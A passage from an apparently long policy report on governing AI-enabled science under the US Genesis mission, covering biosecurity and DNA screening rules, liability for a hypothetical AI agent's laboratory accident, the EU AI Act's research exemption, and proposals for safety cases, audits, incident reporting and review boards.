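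The July policy doesn't mention cloud laboratories, but it counts companies as research institutions. A cloud laboratory that receives federal money for life sciences therefore has to evaluate all its work in that field for the specified dangers. The policy doesn't specify how to check customers. National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* explains that a proposed US Treasury rule would restrict certain American transactions with foreign companies that develop or produce cloud-laboratory infrastructure, among other technologies. That rule concerns investment, so it wouldn't help a laboratory decide whether to accept an order.

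### The US rules in late 2026

Much of the present system follows from Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed on 5 May 2025. Universities had already prepared for a stricter policy on dual-use research that was due to take effect the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order required officials to revise or replace that policy within 120 days. It also suspended federal funding for some experiments and called for new rules on synthetic DNA.

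| Measure | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14292 | In force, including the funding suspension until agencies have the new review system ready |
| Replacement dual-use policy | Issued in July, with institutions due to set up their review bodies by mid-January 2027 |
| DNA screening policy | Issued on 5 November, with full force from October 2027 |
| NIH biosafety policy | Still a draft, with public comments closed on 19 October |

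The replacement dual-use policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, and was released publicly on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means making a biological agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat, when the consequences for society could be serious. Earlier policies relied on lists of agents, but under the new one, reviewers judge the risk of each experiment.

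Researchers first declare in writing whether a proposal might produce one of these outcomes. If it might, a panel of at least five experts at their institution helps assess the risks and plan the safeguards. A single national body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. That body can also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers have declared harmless. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and up to five years of eligibility for life sciences funding.

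Agencies were supposed to create the national body by mid-October and issue guidance to institutions by mid-November. Public reports don't make clear whether they did. The policy also asks the White House science office to convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but it sets no date and doesn't give the group power to stop a project.

The rules for synthetic DNA took longer to settle. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces them from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a condition of federal funding under President Biden, which Trump's order then reversed. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the new policy arrived 15 months late. The policy replaced the 2024 framework about three weeks after the switch to screening by function was due.

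Under the new policy, anyone who spends federal life sciences money on synthetic DNA or RNA must eventually buy it from an approved supplier. The supplier sends every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, to a screening service. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test these services, whereas the old system relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Benchtop machines that make DNA in a laboratory must refuse any job that an approved service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

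Screening services will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. This could help detect a dangerous project divided among several companies, because one agency may receive warnings from more than one of them. It won't help if every part looks harmless, since nobody will have flagged anything.

The biggest gap is that privately funded buyers can still use a supplier that doesn't screen. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier. Its staff point out that companies that screen now compete with companies that save money by not screening. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) describes parallel screening efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers.

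### What false alarms and secrecy cost

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 requests a year, and two are dangerous. A screen that catches 90% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will stop an average of 1.8 dangerous requests and about 1,000 harmless ones a year. If each false alarm costs $500 in staff time and delays, the total is about $500,000 a year, or about $278,000 for each dangerous request stopped.

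That cost may be small compared with the damage the screen prevents. The decontamination after the anthrax letters cost more than $200 million, so on these figures the screen would pay for itself if one in 720 of the dangerous requests it stopped would otherwise have caused similar damage. This estimate excludes the deaths, and a pandemic would be far worse. But if the screen flagged 10% of harmless requests, the cost would rise tenfold, and the platform would delay 10,000 researchers a year to stop the same 1.8 dangerous requests.

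Too many false alarms can also reduce security. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* lists legitimate researchers who evade transport rules to avoid delays as one of the main biological risks at US borders. If screening always delays a scientist's harmless orders, the scientist might evade the platform's rules too. The national body's 90-day review period is almost three times as long as Gemini and Maria took to develop a new reaction, so a robotic laboratory could lose several rounds of work to a mistaken referral.

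A vague definition leads reviewers to flag safe experiments and miss dangerous ones. The test in the July policy is whether experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", and two careful reviewers could easily disagree about that. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends defined, objective criteria that both experts and AI reviewers could apply. Clearer criteria would make decisions more consistent, but a dishonest applicant could also use them to word a proposal so that it avoids being flagged.

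Scientists also disagree about the value of the banned experiments. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued in the *Baltimore Sun* that the country needs gain-of-function research to fight future pandemics. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson replies that they confuse ordinary gain-of-function work with the dangerous kind, which he has long campaigned against. He challenges them to name one drug, vaccine or test that came from the dangerous kind. His distinction is important, but it helps only if reviewers can tell the two kinds apart before the experiment.

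Joshua and colleagues want more than 80% of DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applied only to suppliers that screen, up to 28% of all suppliers could still let a dangerous order through after both targets were met. They therefore also want to make it hard for criminals to identify those suppliers. This secrecy is sensible, but it also prevents honest outsiders from checking which suppliers screen well, and a researcher whose order fails screening may never learn why.

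The researchers who found the flaw in DNA screening software in 2025 handled this conflict well, because companies could repair their systems before the public read about it. NIST could likewise give each supplier its full test results privately and publish combined figures for the industry. These could include the share of test sequences that suppliers missed, the number of harmless orders they stopped and how long the affected customers waited.

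## Legal responsibility and outside scrutiny

Suppose a state university licenses an AI agent from a model company, and a doctoral student uses it to study alloys with an X-ray instrument at a national laboratory. One night the agent confuses micrometres with millimetres and drives a sample into the detector. Repairs will cost $2 million. Before anyone notices, the agent also saves 400 meaningless readings to a shared dataset, and three other teams train models on them.

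Nobody meant any harm, but several people made small mistakes. The student gave the agent broader permissions than it needed. The company had just released a new version of its model, and the platform's gateway switched to it without notice. The laboratory's control software accepted a movement that the instrument couldn't safely make. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues list liability for failures across institutions as one of the field's unresolved problems.

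An AI agent can't be held legally responsible for damage it causes because the law doesn't treat software as a person. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's wrong advice, rejecting the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A 2025 California law stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that they aren't liable because the AI acted autonomously. Responsibility therefore has to fall on a person or institution, and there are five candidates.

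### Who might have to pay

| Party | Possible mistake | Basis for a claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Gave the agent broad permissions | Negligence | Has little money |
| University | Supervised the student poorly | Its agreement with the laboratory, or negligence | State law may limit claims against a public university |
| Model company | Released an agent that confuses units | Its contract with the university, or negligence | The contract probably caps what it owes |
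| Platform operator | Changed the model without notice | Negligence | Federal law limits claims against the government |
| Laboratory contractor | Accepted an unsafe command | Its contract with DOE | DOE usually bears the loss of its own property |

To win a negligence claim, DOE would have to show that somebody owed it a duty of care, fell short of a reasonable standard and so caused the damage. There is little agreement yet on what reasonable care means for a person supervising a laboratory agent. A court might ask whether a careful scientist would have simulated the movement first, or whether she could rely on the laboratory's software to block it.

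Contractors run most of DOE's laboratories, but the government owns the equipment. Under the standard property clause in their contracts, contractors generally pay for damage only in cases such as wilful misconduct by managers or failure to maintain an approved system for looking after property. They probably wouldn't have to pay for damage caused by an ordinary software error. The clause is sensible because few organisations would run a billion-dollar facility for a modest fee if one accident could bankrupt them.

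Suppose a court attributes 30% of the fault to the university, 20% to the model company, and 50% to the platform operator and laboratory, which both work for the government. If each party pays only its own share, DOE can recover at most $1 million of the $2 million, and taxpayers pay the rest. The university owes $600,000. If its contract with the model company caps the company's liability at a year's fees, say $40,000, the university can pass on no more than that. DOE never signed that contract, so the cap wouldn't normally limit DOE's own claim against the company. But DOE would have to prove that the company was careless, and the company holds much of the evidence.

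The three teams with spoiled models would probably do worse. American negligence law mainly compensates injuries and property damage, and often excludes purely financial losses such as a month of wasted salaries. Courts have not settled whether corrupted data counts as damaged property. The teams may get nothing unless the platform's terms promise them something.

Good records would at least make the facts easier to establish. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues propose that each run leave an auditable record of the plan, tool calls, model versions and human approvals. This is mainly so that others can check the science, but in the alloy case the record would also show when the gateway changed the model and what the laboratory's software accepted.

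The institutions could also agree on liability before an accident happens. The partners in the International Space Station agreed not to sue one another for most damage, so each generally repairs its own equipment. A science platform could do the same to avoid years of litigation. But a university that never has to pay when its AI agents break another institution's detector has less reason to supervise them. Charging the user's institution for the first $50,000 of damage, for example, would preserve some of that incentive.

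### What the Genesis order adds

The founding order in the Federal Register directs DOE to write policies on intellectual property but doesn't address who pays for an accident. It also states that it creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government, so a researcher denied access to the platform can't sue merely because DOE failed to follow the order.

She may still have rights under other laws. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions by federal agencies, though not every refusal of machine time would qualify. The Privacy Act lets people claim damages when an agency intentionally or wilfully mishandles their records. That could matter a good deal because, according to MeriTalk, the Department of Veterans Affairs plans to use veterans' health records and genomic data with DOE's supercomputers.

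Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that an executive order can't create legal authority or funding. The 2025 tax and spending law had already given DOE $150 million for scientific AI models, available until September 2026. DOE can attach conditions to the use of its money and machines, but the order gives it no power to inspect a private laboratory that uses neither.

The mission's annual report to the President must cover the training of students, among other topics. DOE could also include accidents, security breaches and complaints from rejected users, but it is not required to. Outsiders could request the report under the Freedom of Information Act, although officials might withhold parts of it as internal advice.

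### What Congress and the auditors have done

The U.S. House of Representatives' *GENESIS Act* (2025) seems to be the only bill so far that would turn the whole order into law. Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, introduced it a week after Trump signed the order. Its single operative sentence would give the order "the force and effect of law", so a future president could no longer cancel the mission just by signing another order.

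The bill would do little for outside scrutiny, because it would also write into law the clauses that deny enforceable rights, depend on future funding and send the report to the President. It had two Republican co-sponsors and no Democratic ones in January, according to AIP's *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act*. It was still in committee in June, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 6360 (119th) Bill Overview*.

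Congress has more influence through the budget. FASEB's *Washington Update* reports that House appropriators support Genesis but told DOE to keep its projects within the original purpose of the programmes that fund them. This instruction is directly relevant to the complaint that Genesis takes money from ordinary research. Such instructions usually aren't legally binding, but agencies rarely ignore them because appropriators set their budgets.

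At hearings, lawmakers have asked questions and received some general assurances. MeriTalk reported that two Democrats urged Darío Gil not to limit partnerships to a select group of companies, and that he agreed. Gil also said that access to each model would depend on the data used to train it. FedScoop reported that lawmakers asked about the dangers of agents without clear limits and of rivals reverse-engineering the mission's models. It separately described how DOE keeps the mission accountable, including through weekly meetings between Gil and the 17 laboratory directors. Those meetings may well keep the mission on schedule, but nobody outside DOE can use them to check its decisions.

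Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Statement at Hearing on Genesis Mission* (2025) that Gil was testifying when Energy Secretary Chris Wright had not yet appeared. Republicans have focused more on foreign access. In a letter to Wright reported by MeriTalk, they objected that 3,200 Chinese nationals had been approved in 2024 to enter laboratory sites or join projects. A Democratic amendment would require DOE to report on unauthorised AI in its computer systems. The House Rules Committee Democrats' *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2027* lists the amendment as submitted but does not show that the House adopted it.

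The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) gives more detail about weaknesses that could affect Genesis, though it doesn't mention the mission. Published three weeks after the order, it urges DOE to set up a comprehensive framework for governing AI and reports that the department was preparing a strategy that would include one.

The inspector general's findings on cybersecurity are more worrying. More than 90% of DOE's funding goes to contractors, and some officials said lines of authority weren't clear. Certain sites followed instructions from the local DOE offices that oversee them but not from the department's chief information officer, and some dismissed his requests as "unfunded mandates". If DOE told every laboratory to install a fix after the alloy accident, it might struggle to find out which ones had done so. It also has fewer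 people to do the checking, because it lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, doesn't appear to have published a review of Genesis. In its 2026 work on DOE construction and other large projects, GAO found that DOE's Office of Science had let laboratory directors, who work for contractors, make important approval decisions for 20 projects at nine laboratories. Officials expect to save money through faster approvals and fewer independent reviews, but GAO says it is too early to judge the effect. If DOE applied the same approach to automated laboratories, a contractor could approve its own safeguards.

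### Platforms that take no federal money

Federal research rules are often conditions of funding. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that academic and corporate platforms could combine scientific data, advanced models and automated laboratories without using the federal system, and so "may be entirely outside federal oversight". That is a little too strong, since laws on workplace safety, pollution and exports still apply. But a workplace safety inspector won't usually ask who approved an AI agent's research plan.

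A robotic laboratory with a federal grant might need an outside panel to review a hazardous project, while an identical laboratory with private investors could start the same project without that review. Biosecurity rules have narrowed this gap for federally funded institutions but haven't closed it.

Companies could partly close this gap themselves. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a proposal for a security consortium of cloud laboratories, whose members would check their customers as many DNA suppliers already do. The consortium could start without a new law and include laboratories in several countries. But a laboratory could avoid the checks by not joining, and it might attract the customers that members had refused.

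### The European exemption for research

How the EU's AI Act applies to an AI system depends mainly on what the system is for, regardless of who funds it. The Act can apply to an American company that offers its system in the EU or whose system produces results for use there. But the Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A separate exemption covers research and testing before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

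A university that built its own agent purely to study alloys could therefore largely ignore the Act. It would lose the exemption if the agent acquired another purpose. If researchers trained a model of the electricity grid and a European utility used it as a safety component in running its network, the Act would treat that use as high-risk, which brings duties on risk management, record keeping and human oversight. Software that rates laboratory technicians' performance would also be high-risk. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

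General-purpose language models don't qualify for the research exemption just because a scientist uses them, since their makers didn't develop them solely for science. If the alloy accident had happened in Europe, the university might have had no duties under the Act for its own research software, while the model company still had its duties.

Losing the exemption often has modest consequences. Most laboratory work isn't on the Act's high-risk list, so a platform that started selling alloy searches to manufacturers might have few new obligations. The EU's revised product liability law wouldn't help the laboratory either, because only individuals can claim and it excludes damage to property used exclusively for work. The law will cover software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, and claimants won't have to prove carelessness.

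### Why rules for model developers miss the laboratory

President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and the auditors would examine the companies that make the models and chips, not the laboratory or DOE, which set the robot's limits and decide who gets machine time.

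State laws have a similar gap. California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. These incidents mainly involve deaths, injuries or catastrophic risks, so a broken detector and 400 bad readings wouldn't count. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also imposes duties on developers of powerful models. A state could require these developers to hire independent auditors, but the state would have much less power over a federal laboratory.

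EU law goes slightly further by requiring makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which can include serious harm to property. Damage to a $2 million detector might qualify. But the report would come from the model's maker, which may not know that the laboratory had failed to set a safe limit.

It makes sense to put some duties on developers, because one flaw in a model can affect thousands of users. But a platform could offer only carefully audited models and still connect an agent to a furnace with no interlock, or reject small universities without explanation.

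### Four ways to add scrutiny

The main proposals differ in who would act and what they could do:

| Proposal | Who would act | Power | Effect in the alloy case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety case | The operator writes it, and DOE or a regulator reviews it | Refuse to let work begin | Somebody has to explain what prevents an unsafe movement |
| Independent audit | An outside auditor | Inspect records and publish findings | The auditor may find that nobody tested the limits |
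| Compulsory incident reports | The operator informs a central body | Warn others and penalise silence | Other laboratories can check the same software |
| Review board | Scientists, engineers and outside members | Suspend an agent, user or instrument | The agent stops everywhere until someone understands the fault |

A safety case is a documented argument that an operation is safe enough, with evidence for each step. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case can also become a formality. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was already safe. A reviewer therefore needs enough expertise and independence to reject a bad argument.

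An audit can find gaps between written rules and daily practice, but its value depends on who hires the auditor and who sees the findings. If the laboratory pays and can keep the report secret, serious criticism may reach only the laboratory's director. The US Department of Energy could avoid this by choosing the auditors and publishing a summary without security details.

Review boards have a good precedent in medicine, where the board that approves a study on people can also suspend it. A science platform's board would need authority across institutions. If only the national laboratory suspended the faulty agent, the student could send it to another instrument the next day.

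DOE could introduce all four on its own platform through contracts and access rules. Unless the owners volunteered, Congress would have to act to extend them to private platforms that take no federal money. Incident reports are probably the easiest to agree on, because a laboratory can describe an accident without letting a competitor inspect its research.

### Would this slow useful research?

The main objection to scrutiny is that it takes time from scientists and rewards caution. If each of the roughly 300 Genesis teams spent 20 working days on a safety case, they would spend 6,000 days in total, or about 27 years of one person's work. A board could add to the caution, since its members might be blamed for an accident but get little credit for a discovery they allowed.

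Much of that work would be repetition. If the teams use 30 types of instrument, the laboratories could spend 20 days on a safety case for each type, and each team could then spend two days explaining anything unusual about its project. This would reduce the total to 1,200 days. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues recommend giving agents autonomy according to the cost, risk and reversibility of their actions, which would exempt many simulations from detailed review. To limit excessive caution, a suspension could expire after ten days unless the board gave written reasons for extending it.

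Accidents cause delays too. If a detector damaged in an accident takes six months to replace, everyone waiting for that instrument loses time, including researchers who never used an agent. Preventing one such accident might save more research time than the safety cases take. It is uncertain whether these accidents are common enough to justify that time, because self-driving laboratories don't publish reliable accident rates.

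Incident reports are a good place for outside scrutiny to begin. The US Department of Energy already requires its contractors to report many laboratory accidents, and it could require those reports to include the AI agent, model version and institutions involved. If every compulsory report leads to punishment, however, people may be tempted to hide mistakes. In American aviation, pilots can report confidentially to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for those who promptly report an unintentional violation. A similar rule would make a student more likely to report that an agent had wrecked a $2 million detector.
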